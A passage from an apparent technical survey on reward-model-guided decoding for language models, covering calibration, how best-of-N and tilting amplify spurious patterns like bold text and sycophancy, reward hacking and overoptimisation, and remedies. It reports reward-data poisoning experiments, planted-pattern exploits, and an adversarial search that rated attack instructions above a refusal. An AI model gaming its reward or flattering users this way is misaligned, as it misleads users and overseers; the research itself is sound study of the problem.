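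The comparison used a simpler version of quantile regression than the one described above, with only a new output layer. On AIME, the new method's calibration error was between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six language models, much higher than the errors Park and colleagues reported after correction. The two evaluations also differ in other ways, so it is unclear which method is better. Ma and colleagues also note that their method depends on the original reward model's ability to rank solutions. When ReasonEval scored solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, calibration worsened the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.22.

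Qiao and colleagues combine several process reward models. A small network first gives more weight to the models predicted to be reliable for the current prefix, and a second step shifts weight towards the lower predictions. If three equally reliable models predict 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, a moderate shift lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.58. This makes the estimate more cautious but uses no information about the language model being steered. If all three models predict 0.9, the result is still 0.9, however weak the language model is.

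### Calibration on new tasks

A correction learned on one task may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 language models that judged answers by giving the probability that each was correct. In 448 of the tests, the uncorrected probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

They then fitted a correction on one of eight tasks, such as mathematics or summarisation, and applied it to another. This did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a correction fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task. Each test used only 24 answers, so these rates are more informative than any single result.

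Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration using only unlabelled answers from the new task, unless it assumes something about how the tasks are related. Two tasks can have exactly the same answers and scores but different success rates, and any method will have a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

Using a reward model with a new language model may be less of a problem if the reward model judges only complete answers, since whether an answer is correct does not depend on which model wrote it. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a 26-billion-parameter judge on 1,024 mathematics answers from four language models, then used it to train a different one, Qwen3-1.7B, by reinforcement learning. On 25,600 answers produced during training, the judge's calibration error was only 0.07.

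Changes in difficulty and subject harmed the judge's calibration more. On problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed, the judge predicted a 28% success rate when the true rate was 17%. On programming problems, only 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 were correct. Recalibrating with 100 labelled programming answers reduced the calibration error on that task from 0.14 to 0.09.

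## How does steering spread spurious patterns through the output?

A spurious pattern is a feature of the text, such as extra length, bold type or a stock phrase, that raises the reward model's score without making the answer better. Such a pattern can turn up in answers to almost any prompt, so steering repeats the same mistake across the output. A wrong score for one unusual answer rarely matters, because the base model may never write that answer.

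### From a small bonus to a common phrase

Suppose that a phrase occurs in a share p of the base model's answers and adds an undeserved bonus b to their scores. Apart from the phrase, these answers are no better or worse than the rest. Tilting multiplies their weight by exp(λb), so the phrase's new share is

p exp(λb) / (1 − p + p exp(λb))

If the phrase occurs in 1% of answers and λb is 3, its share rises to about 17%. The worst case for best-of-N is a bonus so large that any answer with the phrase beats any answer without it. The output then lacks the phrase only if all N samples lack it, so the phrase appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is its original share. For p = 1%, best-of-64 returns the phrase 47% of the time.

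| Share in base answers | Tilting, λb = 1 | Tilting, λb = 3 | Best-of-16, worst case | Best-of-64, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 81% | 99.9% |

Smaller bonuses do less harm. If scores follow a bell curve and the phrase adds one standard deviation to a response's score, best-of-64 raises the share of responses containing the phrase from 1% to about 7%.

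### When a few high scores decide the outcome

Real patterns rarely add the same bonus to every answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived formulas that cover uneven bonuses too. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Under tilting, the share of answers with a given trait changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(λr) over base-model answers with the trait, m₀ is the same average over answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. The trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. For best-of-N, the comparison is between averages of u^(N−1), where u is an answer's rank among the base model's answers.

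Both averages depend heavily on the highest scores, so a trait can spread even if it lowers the average score. Suppose half of the base model's answers correct the user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user. Nine in ten of these score 0 and the rest score 4, so they average 0.4.

| Method | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% |
| Tilting, λ = 0.25 | 48% |
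| Tilting, λ = 1 | 70% |
| Best-of-4 | 23% |
| Best-of-64 | 96% |

Weak steering reduces sycophancy in this example and strong steering increases it, so a test with four samples would give false reassurance about 64.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small if the base model almost never agrees with false claims. Methods that select among the base model's outputs can make an existing pattern more frequent, but they cannot introduce one that the base model never produces.

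### Repetition within one answer

Token-level steering applies the reward at every step, so a bonus can affect the output many times. Suppose a word has a 0.5% chance of coming next at each of 200 steps, so the base model uses it once per answer on average. With λb = 2, its chance per step rises to 3.6%, and the expected number of uses rises to about seven.

This result assumes that the reward model adds a new bonus each time the word is used. If it instead gives a fixed bonus to any text that contains the word, all candidates share that bonus after the first use, because ARGS scores the whole prefix. The bonus then no longer affects the choice between them.

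| When the bonus applies | Expected uses | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 63% |
| Once, to a finished answer with the word | 1.5 | 93% |
| At each step until the word appears | 1.9 | 99.9% |
| Every time the word appears | 7.2 | 99.9% |

The second row shows the tilted distribution for a bonus that rewards only the word's presence. A decoder that scores prefixes overshoots it (third row) because, unlike the exact next-token rule, it doesn't account for the chance that the word will appear later anyway.

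If every use of a spurious pattern earns a bonus, best-of-N can still only choose among complete answers written by the base model. Even if best-of-64 always returned the answer with the most uses, it would average only about four uses per answer. A token-level decoder can build up a text that the base model would almost never write on its own.

Greedy decoding responds more abruptly, because a bonus changes the output only if it makes a different token the most probable. A bonus of λb = 2 cannot lift a 0.5% token above one with a probability of 4% or more, so it usually has no effect. A bonus large enough to get a token chosen once will often get it chosen again at the next similar position.

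### Where undeserved bonuses come from

Many of these bonuses come from the preferences of the people or models that compare answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The preferred answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the rejected ones. In the AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239 words.

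Longer answers may be better, so these averages do not prove a bias. Zhang and colleagues tested formatting in a more controlled way. They took answers that contained a pattern, removed it, and checked how often a scorer favoured the original. With 200 pairs per pattern, a neutral scorer should favour the original close to 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
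| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

Removing a list can make an answer harder to read, so lists may deserve somewhat higher rewards, but this explanation is less plausible for bold text. The biases also differ between reward models, and correcting some can worsen others. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, has a stronger bias towards lists than FsfairX does. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also names paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt as features that can sway reward models.

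A reward model can likewise learn to favour agreement if annotators like answers that confirm what the user believes. In data about harmful requests, refusals are often the better responses, so a reward model may learn to favour the words of a refusal even when the question is harmless. The "Sorry" phrase that Balashankar and colleagues planted in their harmlessness data imitates this problem.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such biases to compression. A reward model must reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, which best preserves features that are easy to detect. Adding a heading is also easier than improving an argument, so good formatting is more common among candidates than better reasoning.

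A very small amount of data can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues started with about 70,000 comparisons, with every example containing bold text or lists removed. They then added pairs in which the answer with bold text or a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs, the reward model favoured bold text 88% of the time, up from 57.5%. For lists, the figure rose from 51% to 77.5%.

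### Why accuracy tests miss them

If a phrase occurs in 1% of answers, about 2% of random pairs contain it in exactly one answer. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 75% of pairs, except that it always picks the answer with the phrase when only one has it. If the phrase is unrelated to quality, accuracy on those pairs drops to 50%, and overall accuracy drops from 75% to 74.5%. Few tests could detect that difference, yet best-of-64 would return the phrase in 47% of its answers.

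Standard benchmarks contain few informative pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 1.5% of pairs in each of the four categories of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, had bold text in only one answer.

### Planted patterns in reinforcement learning

The clearest demonstrations come from training rather than decoding. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) planted errors in reward data and used the resulting rewards to train small text generators. In their main experiment, the generator received the first part of a Sudoku grid as a sequence of numbers and had to write the rest.

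The reward model learned from 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Pang and colleagues mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The reward model was right on 99.3% of test grids, but in a separate check it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7.

Before reinforcement learning, the generator completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Afterwards, about 85% of its outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, although the average reward was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

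In a second experiment, nearly all invalid training grids had a repeat among their last nine numbers, so a reward model could score well by checking only for these repeats. The reward model reached 99.9% test accuracy. The generator learned to avoid these repeats, but 92.8% of its outputs without them were wrong.

A test with real data is closer to token-level steering because the reward applied to single words. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer to judge each word, using expert annotations of errors in Chinese–English translations. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as correct. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three quarters and BLEU fell from 23.1 to 21.0 or less, despite a KL penalty throughout. In another run, "conduct" spread in the same way and produced nonsense such as countries that "conduct the evidence".

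These experiments show that small errors in the data can ruin the output, but not how often this happens. In the Sudoku tests, Pang and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest reward. Training can also amplify a pattern more than selection from a frozen model can, because training changes the generator, which then produces more examples of the pattern for the reward model to score highly. If a frozen generator ended 0.1% of its grids in 7, best-of-64 could raise that share to at most about 6%, and reaching 85% would take about 1,900 samples.

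### Measurements on steered text

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect directly for best-of-n. Selection raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. In the tilting formula, these increases correspond to a λb of only 0.3 to 0.4. If answers with bold text had always won, even best-of-4 would have raised their share to 89%. Other differences between the answers evidently influenced the choice much more than formatting did.

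The evidence for token-level steering is less direct. The repetitive answer about winter gloves in the ARGS experiments looks like the result of a reward bonus applied repeatedly, but a single example cannot show that the reward model caused the repetition. Unsteered greedy decoding was often repetitive too.

### REFORM: using a decoder to find misjudged answers

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used token-level steering on purpose to look for a reward model's errors. Their method, REFORM, searches in two directions:

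- A language model trained to write good answers produces text, while the decoder favours likely tokens that lower the reward. This finds good answers with low scores.
- A language model trained on reversed preferences produces bad answers, while the decoder favours likely tokens that raise the reward. This finds bad answers with high scores.

Both searches use the same prefix scores as ARGS. A failure is a variant of a good answer that scores below the original bad answer, or a variant of a bad answer that scores above the original good one.

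In one example, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with erratic capitals and spelling, scored −1.2, while an answer that described how to carry out the attack scored 2.1. In another, misspelled advice on stealing personal data scored 6.0, higher than the better-spelled originals, which scored 3.4 and 2.8. REFORM found good answers that the reward model misjudged more reliably than random edits or prompting a language model to change a chosen attribute.

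REFORM's search for bad answers with high scores resembles ordinary steering, since both raise the reward one token at a time. The search shows that a decoder can reach serious scoring errors through tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. But REFORM starts from a model trained to write bad answers, so its success rate does not measure how often an ordinary steered model would make the same mistakes.

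Pathmanathan and Huang then added the failures to the training data with the correct labels and retrained the 7-billion-parameter reward model from scratch. They had searched for variants of only 5% of the training pairs. On average, added verbiage, repetition and misspellings affected the new model less, but capital letters affected it slightly more. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Continuing to train the existing reward model on the failures alone takes less compute, but it cut accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing.

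### Scores that change with the wording

A reward model can also give different scores to the same content when it is worded differently. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that they had ranked correctly. GPT-4o tried to keep the meaning while rewriting the words that most influenced the score, for up to 15 rounds. On HH-RLHF, this reversed the ranking in 31–53% of cases.

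A simpler test appended a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one, which reversed 27–76% of the rankings. The paraphrase test is better evidence of a fault, because a warning could reasonably make a reader trust an answer less.

Both tests searched for edits that would cause a reversal, so the percentages do not describe ordinary text. But steering is also a search. If a base model can express the same content in many ways, the decoder will favour the highest-scoring wording, whatever the reason for its score.

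The paper also tests a small correction to the scores that does not require retraining the reward model. Its input comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. On HH-RLHF, the correction restored the right ranking for 81–100% of the test pairs with appended phrases, but only 21–65% of the paraphrased ones. The effect of a paraphrase is spread over many words, so it leaves a less recognisable trace than a fixed phrase.

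### Separating the prompt's intent from the answer's style

Listing every spurious pattern in advance is impractical, but most of these patterns are unrelated to the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, therefore measure how closely an answer relates to its prompt. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder on 20,000 prompts, with four answers each, to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. Since the four answers differ in style but address the same request, the decoder has to rely on what they share.

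The reconstruction error s is low when the answer closely reflects the prompt. When training the reward model, Lu and colleagues add k times the difference in s between the chosen and rejected answers to the difference in reward. Training fits this sum to the human choices, so the reward itself becomes roughly the usual score minus k × s. Answers that could belong to almost any prompt have a high s and therefore get lower rewards.

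The error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. The error was no better than guessing at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers, so it can supplement human preferences but not replace them.

Lu and colleagues then used a 9-billion-parameter reward model for best-of-8. Compared with ordinary training, CARP shortened the average selected answer from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. The win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 41.0%, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%. These changes are small, and without the length of unsteered answers, we cannot tell how much of the original length came from steering.

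The method is weak on harmful requests, where a good answer should not do what the prompt asks. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety category fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and from 83.2% to 79.1% with a 2-billion-parameter reward model, even though Lu and colleagues had switched off the adjustment for extreme cases to limit this problem.

### Training without a pattern does not penalise it

Removing every example of a pattern from the reward data doesn't solve the problem, because nothing in training then determines how the pattern affects the score. Pang and colleagues tested this with a reward model trained only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in other numbers. In another test, a reward model for faithful summaries was trained without any summaries shorter than seven tokens. After reinforcement learning against this model,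 more than 90% of the summaries had at most two tokens.

Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of the pairs in one dataset to remove all bold text and lists, and the reward model became less accurate in all four RewardBench categories.

A reward model can instead learn from examples to ignore the pattern. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two parts, trained one to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, and kept only the second. This reduced how often the reward model favoured bold text from 89% to 50.5%, and lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little overall change in accuracy.

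Such a reward model is neutral towards the pattern and does not penalise it. If the base model uses a stock phrase in 10% of its answers, tilting with a neutral reward leaves the share at 10%, as long as the phrase is unrelated to quality. A penalty with λb = −3 would reduce it to about 0.6%. Developers who want to remove a habit of the base model therefore need a reward that penalises it, for example one trained on comparisons in which the answer with the pattern loses.

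Penalties for a spurious pattern can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs of this in reward models trained to have no length bias. If a reward model marks down long answers regardless of content, brevity becomes the spurious pattern, and steering will produce more answers that leave out something the user needed.

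## Why do answers get worse when the search goes on too long?

A longer search gives the decoder more chances to find a good answer, but also more chances to find one that the reward model badly overrates. If the overrated answers are rare but score highest, the true reward rises and then falls as the search continues, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

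### An example with three kinds of answers

Suppose 10% of the base model's answers to a prompt are good, with a true reward of 1, and 89.9% are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.5. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, which have a true reward of 0 but contain something the reward model overrates, such as one of the stock phrases that steering makes more common. The reward model scores good and ordinary answers correctly but gives every exploit a score of 1.1.

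Best-of-N returns an ordinary answer only if all N samples are ordinary, which has probability 0.899^N. It returns an exploit if the samples include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. Otherwise, it returns a good answer.

| N | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 16 | 18.2% | 80.2% | 1.6% | 0.89 |
| 32 | 3.3% | 93.5% | 3.2% | 0.95 |
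| 64 | 0.1% | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 0% | 35.9% | 64.1% | 0.36 |

The true reward peaks at N = 38. By then the samples almost always include a good answer, so drawing more mostly adds answers that exploit the reward model. Beyond about 600 samples, the selected answer is worse than a single answer drawn without a reward model.

With tilting, the average true reward also rises and then falls as λ grows. It reaches 0.96 at about λ = 13, then drops to 0.65 at λ = 40 and 0.20 at λ = 60.

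### Noise alone does not cause a decline

Many scoring errors only make the gains smaller than they look. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a proxy reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the average true reward rises linearly with the proxy reward, with a slope equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. In this case, searching longer does not lower the average true reward.

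Answers get worse only if the reward model's errors grow towards the top of the ranking. This could happen if the noise in its scores had more extreme values than a bell curve. Gao and colleagues think a more likely cause is that strong optimisation leads to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the search will then eventually find answers so long that this is no longer true.

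### How much best-of-N can lose

Huang and colleagues also proved bounds specific to best-of-N, which depend on coverage and on the reward model's error. If π* is a distribution that returns desirable answers, its coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π*. A lower C means better coverage. In the example, a π* that returns only good answers makes each of them ten times as likely as the base model does, so C is 10.

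ε is again the root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. In the example, only the exploits have an error, so ε² is 0.001 × 1.1², or about 0.0012, and ε is about 0.035.

For rewards of at most about 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the true reward of best-of-N falls short of that of π* by at most

C/N + √N × ε

The first term is the risk that the samples do not include a good enough answer, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of picking an overrated answer. It grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the base model, which gives any error in that answer's reward up to N times the weight. The average error on returned answers is at most ε times the root-mean-square multiplier, which is at most √N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation,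 that a reward model can be accurate on typical base-model answers but not on those that best-of-N typically returns.

Huang and colleagues also proved that this growth can happen. For any sufficiently large N and any ε up to 1/4, there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-N loses about √N × ε, up to logarithmic factors. For example, a reward model that overrates one answer in N by an amount a and scores all others correctly has a root-mean-square error of only a/√N. But the N samples include at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time, and choosing it can lower the true reward by almost a.

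Choosing N to balance the two terms gives an N of roughly (C/ε)^(2/3) and a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Cutting the reward model's error to one eighth therefore cuts the shortfall only to a quarter. Another lower bound shows that, for any N, some cases have a shortfall of about this size. The limit that applies to every sampling method is lower, since it is proportional to ε.

Best-of-N misses that limit because N sets how many candidates the decoder examines and is also the only restriction on how far the output can move from the base model. A user who uses more computing power to examine more candidates therefore also relies more heavily on the highest scores. InferenceTimePessimism, HedgeTune and the "caution" method of *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) are designed to prevent the resulting decline.

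Results are better if π* never makes any answer much more likely than the base model does. The first term then shrinks exponentially, so a modest N is enough, and a well-chosen N comes close to the general limit. This is true of the three-type example and of problems whose answers are either right or wrong. However, the best N can vary by prompt, and the user usually can't tell what it is.

### Does the true reward turn only once?

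The bounds limit the loss but don't show how it changes as the number of samples, N, grows. Khalaf and colleagues studied this using each answer's proxy rank u among the base model's answers. A small increase in N raises the probability of answers ranked above e^(−1/N) and lowers the probability of the rest. This boundary is 94% for N = 16 and 98.4% for N = 64, so whether more samples help depends on a shrinking fraction of top-ranked answers.

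Their theorem applies to methods in which stronger steering consistently shifts probability towards higher ranks. The ratio of an answer's probability under stronger steering to its probability under weaker steering must rise with its rank, and so must the rate at which its log probability changes with steering strength. Best-of-N and tilting both meet these conditions. According to the theorem, the true reward then follows one of four regimes as steering gets stronger: it rises, falls, rises then falls, or falls then rises. The regime depends on how true reward changes with proxy rank at the two ends of the ranking.

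| Regime | True reward at the lowest ranks | True reward at the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank |
| Reward hacking: improvement, then decline | Rises with rank | Falls with rank |
| "Reward grokking": decline, then improvement | Falls with rank | Rises with rank |
| Immediate decline | Falls with rank | Falls with rank |

The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", goes further than its content, since steady improvement is one of the four regimes.

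The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 in the earlier example is excellent, with a true reward of 1, and that the reward model ranks it above the exploits. The average true reward of best-of-N then changes direction twice: it climbs to 0.95, falls to about 0.05 at around 5,000 samples, and returns to 0.95 by 300,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if the average true reward at each proxy rank changes direction at most once from the lowest rank to the highest.

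Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on preferences from a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward. With some of these proxies, the true reward of best-of-N peaked and then declined as N grew. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to steer.

### Averages matter early, extremes matter late

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N, for problems with a right answer, as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean dominates when n is small, but the standard deviation matters more as n grows.

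Accuracy therefore rises and later falls if correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher on average. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is larger by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If it is larger by 0.5, n* is only 7.

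A pairwise accuracy test reflects only how well a reward model selects from a few samples. It measures how often a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, and going from one sample to two improves answer accuracy exactly when this happens more than half the time.

### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

People's judgements are too expensive to collect at every level of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and measured the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward followed

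- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples, the gain would reach zero at about 24 million samples. So best-of-N can pass its peak long before it does worse than the base model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed it in a new run up to N = 60,000.

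Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines in gold reward. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, and it did not raise gold reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

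The experiment leaves out one source of error, because the gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. A decline in the gold model's score shows that a proxy can fail to match the model that supplied its labels. The gap between those labels and what people want adds further error.

The 2022 paper found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

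√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement. Because of the logarithm, extra data raises this ceiling slowly, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. The useful K is even smaller if few comparisons are relevant to a given prompt.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in gains for both best-of-N and tilting. It describes a plateau and does not predict how steeply the true reward falls if the search continues.

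### Do better reward models remove the problem?

The true reward is easy to check in mathematics, so no gold model is needed. Huang and colleagues applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. As N increased, accuracy first rose above the base model's and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

They also compared four reward models at N = 8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model. The MMLU questions covered mathematics and chemistry, and MATH contains competition-style problems.

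| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the others, so only the first of OASST's three results clearly differs from zero. The stronger reward models still produced large gains after thousands of samples. Larger models were not always better, though, since the 3-billion-parameter model did better than the largest one on MATH. Because the comparison uses a single N, it cannot show whether accuracy was higher earlier in the search.

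Yano and colleagues published a more recent test in October 2026. They used leading open reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. The table shows accuracy for all problems and for those on which reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Hacked, N = 32 | Hacked, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
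| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

With these reward models, average accuracy kept rising through 8,192 samples, but on one group of problems the search nearly stopped finding correct answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy on that group stayed near 16% up to 512 samples, then fell steeply.

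Accuracy is expected to fall in a group defined by reward hacking, and the experiment's design makes the fall look sharper. A run that draws 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 will usually include the pool's highest-scoring answer. If that answer is wrong, accuracy on the problem drops towards zero. The figures still show that even good reward models often give the top score to a wrong answer.

In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers had a higher average score than wrong answers, but the wrong answers' scores were more spread out. Under the bell-curve theory, accuracy would eventually fall in all these cases. The turning point, n*, can be very distant, which helps to explain the rising average. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reported means and variances put n* at about 120 for GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For MATH answers by Pythia-12B,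 correct and wrong answers' scores had almost equal spreads, and n* is far beyond any possible budget.

### When search throws away correct solutions

Decoders that score unfinished answers can also drop a promising opening too early. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured this with two 7-billion-parameter language models in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. At each step of a solution, the decoder generated eight continuations of every draft, scored them all with a verifier and kept the best. The verifier was either a process reward model or a value function that predicted the chance of a correct final answer.

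They compared this search with repeated sampling, which writes independent solutions and discards none. They measured the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct, so neither method had to pick a final answer. With the process reward model on GSM8K, search led by more than 20% when each method produced one solution. Repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5% at 32. On MATH, search trailed by nearly 30% at 32 solutions.

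Search improved as the number of solutions grew, but more slowly than repeated sampling. It did worse than repeated sampling despite using more computation, since it wrote eight continuations for each one it kept. When Yu and colleagues kept the number of drafts at eight and increased the number of candidates per step, results did not improve and sometimes got worse. This resembles overoptimisation in best-of-N, with the verifier choosing among more prefixes.

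A search continues only from the drafts it keeps, so one bad choice can eliminate every route to the right answer. This risk grows with each step. If a verifier has a 3% chance at each step of dropping the last workable draft, it will have done so in 26% of cases after ten steps. In repeated sampling, by contrast, an extra independent sample can never remove a correct solution that has already been found.

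Such mistakes accounted for most of the failures. Yu and colleagues examined problems that search with the value function had failed to solve, and tested each partial solution by having the language model finish it several times. In 77–89% of the failures, the decoder had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still lead to the correct answer. The rest failed because the language model had not written a workable partial solution.

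The disadvantage was greatest on the hardest problems, where search should be most useful. With the value function, the disadvantage at 32 solutions grew from 3% on the easiest MATH problems to 24% on the hardest. It reached 33% on the hardest problems when the training data included only easier ones.

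## Can the damage be limited without retraining the language model?

A decoder can use an imperfect reward model more carefully while the language model stays frozen. But scores alone are not enough to tell whether an answer with an unusually high score is excellent or overrated. In the example with three kinds of answers, the rare answers that scored 1.1 were exploits. Another prompt might have the same probabilities and scores, but its rare answers might be the best ones. A decoder that has only samples and scores would treat the two prompts alike, so any rule that improves the answers to one makes the answers to the other worse.

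Each remedy therefore needs another source of information. InferenceTimePessimism, reward shaping, Best-of-Tails and caution rely on the base model's usual answers being reasonable. HedgeTune and SLOP need a sample of answers whose true quality the developer knows. Ensembles need reward models that make different mistakes.

### InferenceTimePessimism: capping the weight of rare answers

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to separate the number of candidates from the strength of steering, which best-of-N ties together. Its target distribution is

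π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × relu((r(x,y) − τ) / β)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Answers that score below the threshold τ get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. The value of τ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. The user sets β, and a larger β keeps the output closer to the base model's.

This distribution maximises the average reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence. If w is the factor by which steering multiplies an answer's probability, the chi-squared divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² over the base model's answers. Setting the derivative to zero gives w as a linear function of the reward. With a KL penalty, log w is linear in the reward instead, so w is exponential.

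As with best-of-N, the average error on returned answers is at most the reward model's error ε times the root-mean-square of w. The mean square of w is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so penalizing that divergence directly limits how much steering can magnify the reward model's errors.

For rewards between 0 and R_max, the linear rule gives no answer a weight above R_max/β + 1. Suppose β is 0.1, one rare answer scores 1, and nearly all others score 0. The linear rule makes the rare answer 11 times as likely as before, while the exponential rule with the same β (λ = 10) makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

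The algorithm has four steps:

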